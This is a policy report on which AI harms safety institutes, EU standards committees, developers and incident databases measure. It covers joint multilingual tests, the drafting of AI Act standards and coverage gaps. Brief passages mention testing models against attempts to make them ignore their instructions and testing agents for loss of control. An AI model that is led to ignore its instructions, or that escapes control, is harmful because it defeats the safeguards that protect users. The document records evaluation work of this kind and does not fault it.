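The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents the change as a renewed focus on the science of measurement. The UK and the US had already dropped "safety" from the names of their institutes.

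The network held its first two joint tests in November 2024 and February 2025, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise*, and published a third in July 2025. The US is not listed as a participant in the last two. Both came before the network changed its name, so the new name cannot explain which harms they covered.

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the February 2025 test, which Singapore's institute led. Members tested two models in ten languages for five types of harm: breaches of privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, violations of intellectual property, and attempts to trick a model into ignoring its instructions. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, also names Japan and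 the UK as leaders. Vij and colleagues don't credit the choice of harms to any one member.

The prompts came from existing sources, with 400 from MLCommons (an industry consortium), 251 from Meta's cybersecurity tests and 48 from a Japanese research centre. Members then produced more than 6,000 translated prompts, and Singapore ran the tests with Moonshot, its own open-source software. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English, though the results in each language were within about 10 to 15% of the English results.

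Language experts affected how members judged the replies. In French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, for instance, models avoided outright refusals, which those cultures would consider impolite. Counting only blunt refusals would have made these models look more willing to comply than they were. The members also concluded that prompts need to be adapted to each culture, not just translated literally.

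The July 2025 test moved on to AI agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led the work on cyberattacks, where the AI Office was one of three members that ran the tests (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise*, 2025). *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) says that members chose fraud and leakage after considering earlier research and risks that were already common. For example, criminals were using AI to write phishing emails, and personal assistants were starting to handle private data.

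Again, most of the tasks came from public datasets. Kenya wrote ten of the roughly 80 fraud tasks, including some on phishing and impersonation. Averaged across the languages, the larger of the two models behaved safely in about 46% of tasks and the smaller one in about 23%. With only 156 tasks per language and one run of each, small differences between languages mean little.

The members disagreed about some tasks, such as whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without anonymizing it. A clinician would know what information doctors need to treat a patient, and a privacy lawyer would know what the law allows. The members settled part of the disagreement by discussion and recommend agreeing on such cases before testing begins.

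In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed its first guide to good practice, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). According to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guide builds on earlier NIST guidance and is meant mainly for outside evaluators. It could improve automated tests for any harm, but human-subject studies may fall further behind if countries first standardise a method that involves no users.

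### Why the institutes' tests resemble one another

Institutes that take part in the same test measure the same harms, regardless of who works for them. Their other work varies more, since only Singapore's included a large study of cultural bias. Singapore's most recent tests, however, have moved closer to those of other countries. Besides the 2026 challenge, Singapore and South Korea tested whether agents leak data while doing 12 realistic tasks, such as customer service. They found that an agent can complete its task correctly and still mishandle data (Singapore AISI, *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge 2026 Report*, 2026).

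The February 2025 test is the clearest sign that expertise is not enough to get a harm measured. Bias was not among the five harms it covered, although Singapore led the test and nine of the 46 contributors had recent experience of testing for bias. Seven of the nine had worked on the bias challenge for IMDA, and the other two had been Japanese participants in it.

A likely reason is that the network wanted prompts it could use straight away, and IMDA had not yet turned its data into a benchmark. The members may also have found it easier to agree about crime than about which stereotypes are harmful in ten languages. *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (Wählisch, 2026) points out that an institute which criticises a company too forcefully may lose access to its models. But lack of access can't be the reason here, because the two models in this test, Mistral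 Large and Gemma 2, were open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run them.

These cases are too few to separate the explanations. The network's ten members share tests, software and some of the same people, so they are not independent examples. The two Singapore challenges are easier to compare, but the harm, the partner organisation and the scoring all changed between them, and AI applications had become more common. The cases do show that local experts can change what a test contains once an institute has chosen the harm, but there is much less evidence that experts changed that choice.

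The German government decided in June 2026 to create an AI Security Institute, and Wählisch reports that four cities are competing to host it. Munich points to its technology companies and researchers, Berlin to its ministries, Darmstadt to its engineering and cybersecurity, and Saarbrücken to its computer science. None of the cities cites medicine or social science. The institute's remit is also undecided. Bitkom, the digital industry's association, wants it to concentrate on threats to national security and technological sovereignty, while researchers at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence want it to also cover areas such as employment and health care. If Germany gives a broad remit to an institute staffed mostly by security engineers, its first tests will show whether the remit or the staff has more influence on which harms it measures.

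## AI standards committees: who drafts and what the standards require

Safety institutes test individual models, usually with the developer's consent. A European standard can affect every company that sells a "high-risk" AI system in the EU, such as software for hiring staff or marking exams, including companies whose products no institute will test. The EU's AI Act sets broad requirements for these systems and leaves most of the technical detail to standards committees. In October 2026, one of the committees' standards became the first to gain legal effect under the Act.

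### From a national committee to a published standard

ISO and IEC write AI standards through a joint subcommittee, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, or SC 42 for short. CEN and CENELEC have had their own committee, JTC 21, since June 2021. Both committees draw on national standards bodies, such as DIN in Germany and AFNOR in France. Each national body runs a "mirror committee", which follows the work and agrees on the country's position. A harmonised European standard normally goes through six steps:

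1. An organisation pays to join a national standards body and asks for a place on its mirror committee.
2. The national body appoints experts to JTC 21's working groups.
3. A working group calls for contributions, drafts the text and discusses comments until it reaches consensus. Its members speak for themselves or their employers, not for their countries.
4. CEN and CENELEC send the draft out for public enquiry, and anyone can comment through a national body.
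5. The national bodies vote on the final draft.
6. The European Commission checks the text against the law and decides whether to cite it in the Official Journal.

SC 42's standards follow a similar route, but the process ends when the national bodies approve the text.

ISO and IEC define consensus as general agreement without sustained opposition, on any substantial issue, from an important part of the interests concerned, so it doesn't require unanimity. The convenor, who chairs the working group, decides when the group has reached consensus. People outside the group can't sustain opposition, so if no psychologist attends, a gap that only a psychologist would notice won't delay the text.

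SC 42's decisions often carry over to Europe. JTC 21's official scope, listed in iTeh's *CEN/CLC/JTC 21*, includes considering SC 42's standards for adoption. According to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in*, more than a third of the standards JTC 21 was developing closely resembled ISO/IEC ones. But the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 5* (2024) reports that JTC 21 declined to develop its standards on risk management and trustworthiness jointly with ISO and IEC because European needs were different.

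The first standard to support the AI Act, EN 18286 on quality management, took about a year to go from enquiry draft to legal effect. The draft dates from October 2025, and the national bodies' vote closed on 11 June 2026 (CEN, *Artificial intelligence*, 2026). The standard became applicable on 14 October, after the Commission cited it in the Official Journal (Digital Policy Alert, *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*). Companies are not yet under much pressure to use it, because a law that came into force in July postponed the obligations for high-risk systems (text in Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

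### Who can afford to take part

Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, interviewed more than ten people active in European AI standards, including Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired JTC 21. Several spoke anonymously, and the group chose whom to interview, so their accounts are better evidence of which obstacles exist than of how common those obstacles are.

A membership fee matters little to a multinational, which can join the national body of every country where it has an office. One expert described a meeting where people from seven countries voiced very similar opinions and turned out to have the same line manager. An independent epidemiologist would have to pay the fee for one country, and usually for travel and hotels too. Four organisations representing small companies, consumers, workers and the environment receive EU funding to take part, but they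 have no vote.

Taking part also requires a lot of time. Natalia Giorgi of the trade union confederation said that attending the meetings and combining her side's comments was a full-time job. An expert from a non-profit waited nine months for access to documents. An officer on one national AI committee said that about 20 people follow the work and at most five write the standards. A long membership list may therefore include many specialists who do none of the drafting.

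Confidentiality affects which disciplines the committee can consult. Under CEN and CENELEC's rules, working documents should stay within the bodies cooperating in the work. Participants also promise to reveal "neither the identity nor the affiliation" of others when using information missing from the official minutes. For example, a trade union's expert who wants to know whether a draft clause would detect stress among warehouse workers can describe the problem to an occupational psychologist but shouldn't show them the draft. A large company can more easily than a union appoint a second employee to the committee, who could then read the draft.

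The public enquiry partly solves this, since anyone can comment, although a copy of the quality management draft cost at least €149.80 in Germany, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). But comments may come too late to change much. In October 2025, with the AI standards behind schedule, CEN and CENELEC decided that key standards could skip the formal vote if the enquiry result was positive. The committee would then leave any comments for the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). A psychiatrist who pointed out a missing harm during the enquiry would have to wait for that version. CEN and CENELEC called the measure exceptional and temporary, and they did hold a vote on the quality management standard.

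### Two counts of JTC 21's members

CEN and CENELEC don't publish a list of JTC 21's members. Two attempts to count them point in opposite directions.

| | Corporate Europe Observatory | Questionnaire cited by the Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Early 2025 | Launched 14 March 2025 |
| Method | Searches of LinkedIn and other online profiles | Experts answered questions about themselves |
| People counted | 143; the Commission estimated more than 200 members | Not given in the Commission's reply |
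| Business | Corporations 54 (38%), consultancies 24 (17%) | Less than half |
| Others | Academia and think tanks 23 (16%), civil society 13 (9%), remainder 29 (20%) | Civil society, public authorities, academics and independents: more than half |
| Discipline | Not recorded | Not among the criteria named |

The questionnaire came from JTC 21's own task group on inclusiveness, which a trade union representative chairs. The European Commission cited its result in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. Yet the Commission had earlier told Corporate Europe Observatory that most participants still came from industry.

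How consultants were classified could account for the whole difference between Corporate Europe Observatory's figures and the Commission's. Corporate Europe Observatory grouped consultants with corporations because they don't have to disclose publicly who pays them, but a self-employed consultant filling in a questionnaire might well tick "independent". Of the 143 people on the committee, 65 worked for neither a corporation nor a consultancy. If all 65 fit the Commission's four categories, those categories would exceed half if just seven of the 24 consultants called themselves independent. If all 24 did, the share would be 62%.

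The questionnaire and the online search may also have reached different people. Suppose that JTC 21 had 200 members, 110 of them from companies and consultancies. If 40% of those 110 answered the questionnaire and 70% of the other 90 did, the Commission would receive 44 answers from business and 63 from everyone else. Non-business experts would then make up 59% of the respondents but only 45% of the committee. The online search could have overrepresented business, because consultants have a commercial reason to advertise a seat on the committee and civil servants usually don't. Corporate Europe Observatory says there is no reason to assume such a bias.

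Neither count is a good guide to voting power, because the national bodies hold the votes. In France, companies hold more than half of the seats on the AI mirror committee, academics and researchers 18% and civil society 4%. In the Netherlands, 30 of the 52 listed members come from industry. Two of the British committee's 89 members come from civil society. Corporate Europe Observatory took these figures from lists that the national bodies publish, so they are more reliable than its count for JTC 21.

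All of these figures concern affiliation, not discipline. But many LinkedIn profiles list degrees, so a researcher could repeat the search and count disciplines.

The Commission's statements give some idea of the disciplines it expects on the committee. It wrote to the Ombudsman that the work "requires highly technical profiles and industry expertise", and told Corporate Europe Observatory that its request to CEN and CENELEC stressed the need for expertise in fundamental rights, a field in which many experts are lawyers. Neither statement mentions medicine, psychology or epidemiology. The statements don't show who actually attends.

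### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, in July 2025. She can examine how the Commission supervises standards bodies, but not CEN and CENELEC themselves, which are private organisations. In the letter that opened her inquiry that September, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she noted that CEN and CENELEC would have to make broad choices about safety and fundamental rights as well as technical choices. She also asked for a list of JTC 21's members and their affiliations.

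The Commission replied on 12 February 2026 that it held no official statistics on members' affiliations. The committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert. The Commission argued that draft standards and minutes are not part of EU law, so there is no overriding public interest in releasing them, and that their release would harm CEN and CENELEC commercially. It also rejected applying the conflict-of-interest rules that govern its own expert groups, because those rules would exclude the AI companies whose knowledge the committee needs.

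Anjinho was not fully satisfied. In April she wrote that the EU's Court of Justice had found an overriding public interest in access to finished harmonised standards, but had not decided whether the same was true of agendas, minutes and lists of participants (European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*).

The Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 with a finding of no maladministration. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, reviewed the substance of their standards before approving them, and was working to increase civil society's participation. She still encouraged the Commission to use the means at its disposal to make the standards bodies more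 transparent, and suggested several ways to do so.

The finding clears the Commission's supervision of the process but does not address whether the committee has the expertise it needs. Outsiders cannot check that without a record of the members' disciplines, which Corporate Europe Observatory did not ask for.

### What the international standards contain

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is a management system standard. It requires an organisation to have an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and review its own performance. The organisation must also assess how its AI systems could affect individuals and society, but the standard does not specify which harms to look for, how to measure them or how much harm is acceptable.

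Two other standards give guidance on parts of that process. ISO/IEC 23894 covers managing AI risks, and ISO/IEC 42005 covers assessing an AI system's impact on people and society. Neither sets requirements. A company that followed 42005 carefully might well discover that its chatbot makes some users dependent, but it would have to find its own scale for measuring dependence.

The documents on bias are more specific. ISO/IEC TR 24027, from 2021, describes ways of measuring bias, according to DIN's *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making*. The measures can conflict. Suppose 80% of loan applicants in one group would repay, and 60% in another. Software that approved exactly those people would look biased to someone who compared approval rates, but not to someone who checked whether reliable borrowers in both groups got their loans. A statistician can calculate either measure, but choosing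 between them calls for other kinds of expertise, because a committee would need to know why the groups differ and what the law says.

A later document, ISO/IEC TS 12791, describes ways to reduce bias once someone has found it. CEN-CENELEC's *CEN/CLC ISO/IEC/TS 12791:2024* (2024) covers only classification and regression, in which software sorts cases into categories or predicts a number. It would apply to software that ranks job applicants, but not obviously to the chatbot in Singapore's bias test that gave three prisoners ethnically stereotyped names. *Standardised bias?* notes that JTC 21's first approved documents on bias and data quality, including its version of this one, are technical specifications or recommendations, not full standards.

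### Why ISO/IEC 42001 failed the Commission's check

Article 17 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. Corporate Europe Observatory's interviewees describe a strong push, particularly from large US companies, to use ISO/IEC 42001 for this. The dispute over whether to use it delayed work on a European standard by more than a year. A Microsoft employee who had edited 42001 for SC 42 also became JTC 21's editor on the subject.

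The Commission decided that 42001 was unsuitable because its concept of risk and overall objective differed from the Act's. ISO treats risk mainly as something an organisation faces, while the Act defines it as the chance and severity of harm to people's health, safety or fundamental rights. If a company's hiring software unfairly rejects 200 applicants who are unlikely to find out, the company may face little risk even though the harm to the applicants is substantial. Under ISO's definition, the company could also weigh measures to protect applicants against its own opportunities and profits.

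ISO/IEC 42001 deals with an organisation and its processes, whereas the EU AI Act regulates products. Their objectives differ because a well-run company can still sell a harmful product.

One expert who works on both committees told Corporate Europe Observatory that nobody in SC 42 had challenged the definition of risk until JTC 21 considered it in the context of a law. Many company experts also sit on both committees, so some of the same people reached a different result once a law required it. This suggests that the committees' mandates mattered more than their members' disciplines. But interviewees also said that JTC 21 was more diverse than its international counterpart, so new participants may have helped to expose the problem.

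### The European standards

EN 18286 replaces 42001 for Article 17. Its October 2025 draft, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), defines quality as compliance with the Act's requirements for companies that provide AI systems. The draft has clauses on checking the system before release, monitoring it afterwards and reporting serious incidents. An annex describes how to consult people about fundamental rights, but the annex is "informative", so a company can ignore it and still meet the standard. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) reports that ANEC, which represents consumers in European standards work, contributed from the beginning.

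CEN-CENELEC's standard *AI Risk Management* (2026) is still a draft and went out for enquiry in May 2026. It would require a company to identify hazards, estimate the probability and severity of each harm, reduce the risks and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The draft requires the company to set objective criteria for that decision "but does not specify acceptable risk levels".

Suppose two companies sell similar hiring software, and each product wrongly rejects qualified women five percentage points more often than qualified men. One company's criteria allow a gap of two points and the other's allow ten. The first company has to fix its product, while the second can argue that its product is acceptable, though it would need to defend its criteria and discrimination law would still apply. A company that tolerates more harm therefore has less work to do under the standard,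 unless an inspector or a court objects.

The draft does leave room for studying people. Its section on testing covers trials in real-world conditions, which can include usability studies and may need participants' informed consent. A psychologist could make good use of that section, but an engineer could probably satisfy it with a trial that measures only the system's accuracy.

The draft's definition of "state of the art" may matter more for neglected harms. A company has to take the state of the art into account when it judges whether a system is suitable for the market. A note defines the term as generally accepted good practice in technology, which need not include experimental research. Researchers have measured dependence on chatbots on a large scale only since 2025, so a company could reasonably say that no accepted method for measuring it exists yet. Harms that specialists have only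 recently learned to measure are therefore easier to leave out, whoever sits on the committee.

The draft standard on bias, prEN 18283, is at an earlier stage; DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* lists a version dated November 2026. It will define measures of bias and set requirements for assessing and treating it. StandICT.eu's *prEN 18283 AI Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias* gives a scope that includes bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification", where the deployer is the organisation that uses the system. A company that has never thought about caste is unlikely to specify caste bias as unwanted. In Singapore's test, Indian participants added caste to a list based on an American benchmark, which shows how much can depend on who writes the specification. But because the scope only "includes" bias that companies specify, the committee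 is free to cover other bias too.

A related draft, prEN 18284, defines measures of dataset quality, such as how well a dataset represents a population (StandICT.eu's *Artificial Intelligence -- Quality and governance of datasets in AI*). These measures are useful, but they don't show whether a system trained on the data causes harm. For example, hiring software trained on perfectly representative records of past decisions could learn to repeat past discrimination.

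| Document | Does it set a harm indicator? | Does it set a test? | Does it set a threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001, management system | No | No | No |
| ISO/IEC 23894, risk guidance | No | No | No |
| ISO/IEC 42005, impact guidance | No | No | No |
| ISO/IEC TR 24027, measuring bias | Describes several | Describes methods | No |
| ISO/IEC TS 12791, reducing bias | Not its purpose | Not its purpose | No |
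| EN 18286, quality management | No | The company checks its own system | No |
| prEN 18228, risk management (draft) | The company chooses | The company writes a test plan | The company sets its own |
| prEN 18283, bias (draft) | Yes, measures of bias | Yes, requirements for assessment | None in its published scope |
| prEN 18284, datasets (draft) | Only for data quality | Yes, for datasets | None in its published scope |

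Only bias has its own indicators. A company that follows the risk management process may still measure other harms well, but it keeps the results in its own records. Companies may also use different indicators, so nobody could combine their results to learn whether a harm was becoming more common.

Committees have reasons other than missing expertise to write process requirements rather than limits on outcomes. The same European standards have to work for exam marking, hiring and critical infrastructure, and no single limit would suit all three. Hallensleben told Corporate Europe Observatory that standards bodies tend to focus on process more than outcomes, which can make outcomes harder to enforce. Companies may also prefer process requirements, since an enforceable limit could force them to redesign a product.

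The Commission's checklist also affects what JTC 21 can write. It calls for reproducible tests that can demonstrate compliance in an objectively verifiable way. A fixed set of prompts meets that condition more easily than a month-long trial with lonely users. The checklist also calls for requirements about the product rather than the company's competence or resources, so a clause requiring companies to employ a clinician could conflict with it. This rule cannot be absolute, because the drafts on quality management and risk management both include clauses on staff competence.

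### Energy and water

Environmental harm offers a small test of whether a harm goes unmeasured when the group concerned with it is missing. The Environmental Coalition on Standards (ECOS) is the organisation the EU funds to represent environmental interests. The Commission told the Ombudsman that ECOS was "less active" in AI standards and seemed to follow the work without taking much part in technical discussions. If participation determines what a committee measures, the standards should contain little about energy and water.

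The risk management draft fits that prediction. It counts environmental damage only when the damage can affect people's health, safety or fundamental rights. A data centre's water use could count if it left neighbours short of water. Carbon emissions would be harder to count, because no one can trace a particular illness to a particular AI system. However, the draft's definition of a serious incident, taken from the AI Act, does include serious harm to the environment.

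Other documents fit less well. The October 2025 draft on quality management has a clause of about a page called "Environmental sustainability". Because the clause is part of a management system standard, it is more likely to require companies to consider energy use than to limit it. JTC 21 is also preparing prEN 18287, which, according to StandICT.eu's *Artificial Intelligence*, describes a framework for measuring the environmental impact of AI systems and guidelines for reducing it. StandICT.eu, which supports experts who work on standards, lists someone from the IT company Sopra Steria with a project on leading "a European Sustainable AI Standard".

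The committee has therefore begun to define indicators while the environmental organisation, ECOS, mostly observes. The people drafting prEN 18287 may include environmental scientists who work for companies, so this progress doesn't show that the committee can do without environmental expertise. The absence of an interest group is thus poor evidence that a discipline is missing. ECOS might still have asked for a stricter requirement, such as a limit on the energy a system may use for each task.

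The standards bodies' mandate probably explains more of the gap. The Commission says its request to CEN and CENELEC covers the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, such as those on data, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. None of these requirements limits energy or water use. Article 40 of the Act separately requires the Commission to request standards that help to reduce AI's energy consumption, but it refers to reporting and documentation, not limits. The request's scope could also explain why ECOS stayed in the background, since ECOS has to divide its staff among many kinds of products and this request offered it so little to work on.

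Ease of measurement is a weaker explanation, at least for energy, because a data centre already has electricity meters. Working out how much of that electricity one AI system uses is harder when thousands of jobs share the same machines, and companies may not want competitors to know the answer. The Commission has been slow on this too. In October 2026, the Ombudsman closed another inquiry, on general-purpose AI models, by encouraging the Commission to fulfil the Act's objectives on energy data (European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data* (2026)). More environmental scientists on JTC 21 could improve the method in prEN 18287 but could not make companies disclose their electricity figures.

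## Which harms are measured and which are not

Safety institutes and standards committees do only part of the measuring. Developers publish test results when they release a model, and outside researchers test many models afterwards. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) covers the reports that accompanied 186 model releases and 248 later sources, most of them from outside evaluators.

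They scored each report from 0 to 3 on seven subjects. A 0 means the report doesn't mention the subject, and a 1 means a vague mention, such as "we check for bias". A 2 means a result with little about the method, and a 3 means enough detail to understand the test. They excluded joint work with bodies such as the UK institute because it concerned subjects like biosecurity.

| Subject | Release reports with nothing on it | Results from outside evaluators |
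|---|---|---|
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 50% | 1,388 |
| Financial cost | 54% | 164 |
| Environmental cost | 59% | 154 |
| Unequal performance across groups | 65% | 386 |
| Bias and stereotypes | 67% | 465 |
| Privacy | 83% | 162 |
| Working conditions of data workers and content moderators | 92% | 0 |

An outside source that tested several models counts once for each model. About half of all the outside results concern sensitive content.

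Developers' reports scored 0.77 on average and outside evaluations 2.64. These averages exaggerate the difference in quality, because the team searched for outside evaluations by subject and nearly all those it found contained a result, while a developer scored 0 for every subject it left out. Without the zeros, developers' reports average about 1.7, so roughly half of the gap comes from developers leaving subjects out and half from developers giving less detail. The scores also measure how fully someone described a test, not whether the test was good.

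Developers' reporting has become less detailed. The average score across the seven subjects fell from 1.25 in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.28 in the second quarter of 2025, then rose to 0.66 in the third. The 2022 figure covers only four models, and the mix of companies changes each quarter, so comparing releases from the same company is safer. Meta described its bias tests in detail for OPT and the first two Llama models, but only vaguely for the newest model in the study. Environmental reporting fell furthest, from 2.25 to 0.18 over the same three years, and did not recover in the last quarter. Bias reporting rose that quarter to its highest score since early 2023, though 11 models are too few to show a lasting change.

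Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten people from organisations that develop models. One said that in the current political climate bias is "something we downplay". Another said companies keep quiet about the environment because they don't want to look bad. At least some developers used to report their environmental impact, so they know how to do it.

### Other counts of coverage

The *AI Index Report 2026*, Stanford HAI's annual survey of AI, found a similar gap among leading models. Almost all developers publish scores on the same tests of general ability, such as mathematics and coding. But the report's table of nine benchmarks for safety, fairness and related subjects is mostly blank, and only Claude Opus 4.5 had results for more than two. The 2024 and 2025 editions noted the same problem. The nine benchmarks include tests of hacking and dangerous knowledge, so developers' reluctance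 to publish comparable results extends beyond social harms, though they may still run such tests privately.

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 170 (81%) test only for known risks that their designers chose in advance, while two look for entirely unforeseen ones. Gaikwad (2026) points out in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* that running a benchmark more thoroughly can't reveal a harm its designers left out. Only 36 of the 210 benchmarks distinguish between more and less severe harm, so in the others an insult may count as much as instructions for suicide.

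A benchmark also doesn't measure how often people encounter a harm. To estimate this, Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying the share of test requests on a subject that a model fails to refuse by the share of real requests on that subject. Claude 3 Haiku, an older model, failed to refuse 2.2% of test requests about self-harm and 15.2% of those about sexual content. These subjects made up 0.05% and 5.93% of requests in a collection of real conversations. By this estimate, the model would comply with a self-harm request about once in every 90,000 real requests and with a sexual one about once in every 110. (The paper prints a lower figure for sexual content, which doesn't match its own inputs.) The estimate assumes that the model refuses real requests on a subject as often as it refuses the test ones.

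### Ten harms, stage by stage

Naming a harm is the easiest of the four stages. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, a research group, has catalogued more than 1,600 AI risks from over 65 frameworks and papers. All ten harms in the table below appear on some official or expert list, so the table starts at the second stage.

The columns for indicators and repeated tests include only work by safety institutes and standards bodies. The threshold column also includes AI companies' voluntary safety policies, but not general laws, such as those against discrimination. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), most of these company policies cover two to four risks from the same short list: hacking, weapons of mass destruction, manipulation and loss of control.

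| Harm | Indicator | Tested repeatedly | Threshold or requirement | Who else measures it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber misuse | Yes | Yes | Voluntary company policies | Security firms count attacks and software flaws |
| Biological misuse | Yes | Yes | Voluntary company policies | Companies test their own models |
| Loss of control | Yes | Yes | Voluntary, at some companies | Companies and non-profits test AI agents |
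| Persuasion | Yes | No, but the UK ran three large experiments | Voluntary, at a few companies | Universities run trials |
| Emotional dependence | Yes | No, but the UK ran trials and a survey | None | OpenAI scans conversations; universities run trials |
| Discrimination | Yes | No, but Singapore ran a large test | A draft European standard requires assessment without setting a limit | Outside evaluators test models |
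| Harm to children | No | No | None | Child-safety groups and universities publish benchmarks |
| Labour effects | No | No | None | Statistical offices count jobs and wages |
| Environmental cost | In a draft European standard | No | None | Utilities meter data centres |
| Concentration of power | No | No | None | Competition authorities track market shares |

Some of these ratings are debatable. "Harm to children" gets a "no" for an indicator because the institutes have published no measure of how chatbots affect children, although NIST's 2024 risk profile covers sexual abuse images. A "yes" can also rest on a weak indicator, such as the microbiology questions the UK institute once used for biological misuse.

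The three harms that institutes test repeatedly all involve something dangerous that a model could do or help someone do, while the others mostly concern effects on users or society. The amount of research on a harm doesn't explain this order. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) found 21 cases of AI safety research addressing the design of biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, and 20 addressing political destabilisation and AI-assisted coups. Yet biological misuse has reached the fourth stage, while institutes have no indicator for a coup.

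Company policies could permanently exclude some harms. OpenAI's and Meta's policies cover only risks that are plausible, measurable, severe and new, and whose harm is either instantaneous or irremediable. Emotional dependence grows slowly, and many users may recover from it, so it would probably fail the last test however many people it affected. Stanford HAI notes that most AI safety frameworks deal with false or toxic replies, so they leave out harms from an ongoing relationship with a chatbot.

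### Harms that other bodies measure

Statistical offices already count jobs, so a safety institute has little reason to. Their figures show how many people work in translation or customer service, but not how many lost their jobs because of AI. A labour economist could estimate that by comparing occupations that AI affects more with those it affects less. Electricity figures have a similar gap, because they cover the total that data centres use but not AI's share of it.

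Some benchmarks now also cover these subjects. *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026), for example, includes employment and energy consumption, though testing a model alone cannot show how many jobs have been lost.

For other harms, no one has even the total. The study of social impacts found no outside evaluation of how developers treat the people who label their data and moderate their content, and 92% of release reports did not mention it. Outsiders would struggle to evaluate this because only the developer knows how many workers it uses, in which countries and for which tasks. Concentration of power can be measured only in part. Competition authorities can calculate a company's market share, but a government could use AI to entrench itself without changing any company's share.

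### What incident databases count

Incident databases collect reports of harm that has already happened, or nearly did, so they can include harms that nobody thought to test for. The AI Incident Database, which opened in 2020, relies on human editors. It recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI. The OECD's monitor uses software to search the news in many languages, and found 435 incidents in January 2026, more than the AI Incident Database recorded in all of 2025.

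Neither number is a rate, so if twice as many people use chatbots, the number of incidents may double without chatbots becoming any more dangerous. Journalists may also report more cases once a subject is in the news, and the AI Incident Database draws heavily on English-language media.

Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, classified 1,331 incidents involving children, mostly from the OECD's monitor. The largest group was harms to dignity and identity, with 475 incidents, including 316 cases of sexualisation, such as fake nude images of classmates. Psychological harms followed with 409, of which only 79 involved compulsive use. The researchers warn against concluding that compulsive use is rarer, because a harm that builds up in private seldom produces an event newspapers can report.

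The researchers attributed 779 of the incidents (59%) mainly to how people deployed, designed or governed a product, and 196 (15%) to the model's technical failures. They call these findings provisional because the people who classified the incidents agreed only moderately about what had gone wrong. Still, a perfect score on a model test would not have helped the girls in the fake images, who had never used the software.

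The way researchers classify an incident can also hide a harm. In one case, a 14-year-old boy died by suicide after months of conversation with a character on Character.AI. Jiao and colleagues allowed only one code per incident for harm to the individual, so they recorded his death as loss of life. A reader who looked up "self-harm" would find 69 incidents but not this one. His attachment to the character appears only in the code for how the system failed.

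Epidemiologists have long dealt with such problems, and at least one is now working on them for AI. The MIT AI Risk Initiative helps classify cases from the AI Incident Database and, unusually, publishes its team members' backgrounds. An engineer leads the classification work, and the wider core team includes several people with psychology degrees. A collaborator with a doctorate in infectious disease epidemiology is investigating which of her field's methods could help monitor harms from AI.

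### Delusions, self-harm and suicide since 2023

The first clinical warning about chatbots and delusions came from a psychiatrist, Søren Dinesen Østergaard. According to *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how patients use language models, he suggested in 2023 that chatbots could worsen delusions in people prone to psychosis. He argued that the conversations feel real, while the technology is obscure enough to leave room for paranoia. This was a hypothesis with no cases to support it.

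The death of the 14-year-old in 2024 drew wider public attention to the subject. His mother sued Character.AI that October, in one of the first such lawsuits. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI. The following month the US Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, ordered seven companies to explain how they test and monitor the effects of companion chatbots on children.

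NIST named emotional entanglement with AI as a risk in July 2024, and the UK AI Security Institute made emotional dependence a priority in July 2025. The UK institute's studies measured attachment, mood and signs of withdrawal. Neither it nor CAISI appears to have published how often chatbot users experience delusions or harm themselves.

Meanwhile, clinicians were publishing individual cases. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old whose psychosis had improved little after six weeks of medication and who had begun to spend most evenings alone with an AI chatbot. The case raises the possibility that a chatbot might interfere with treatment.

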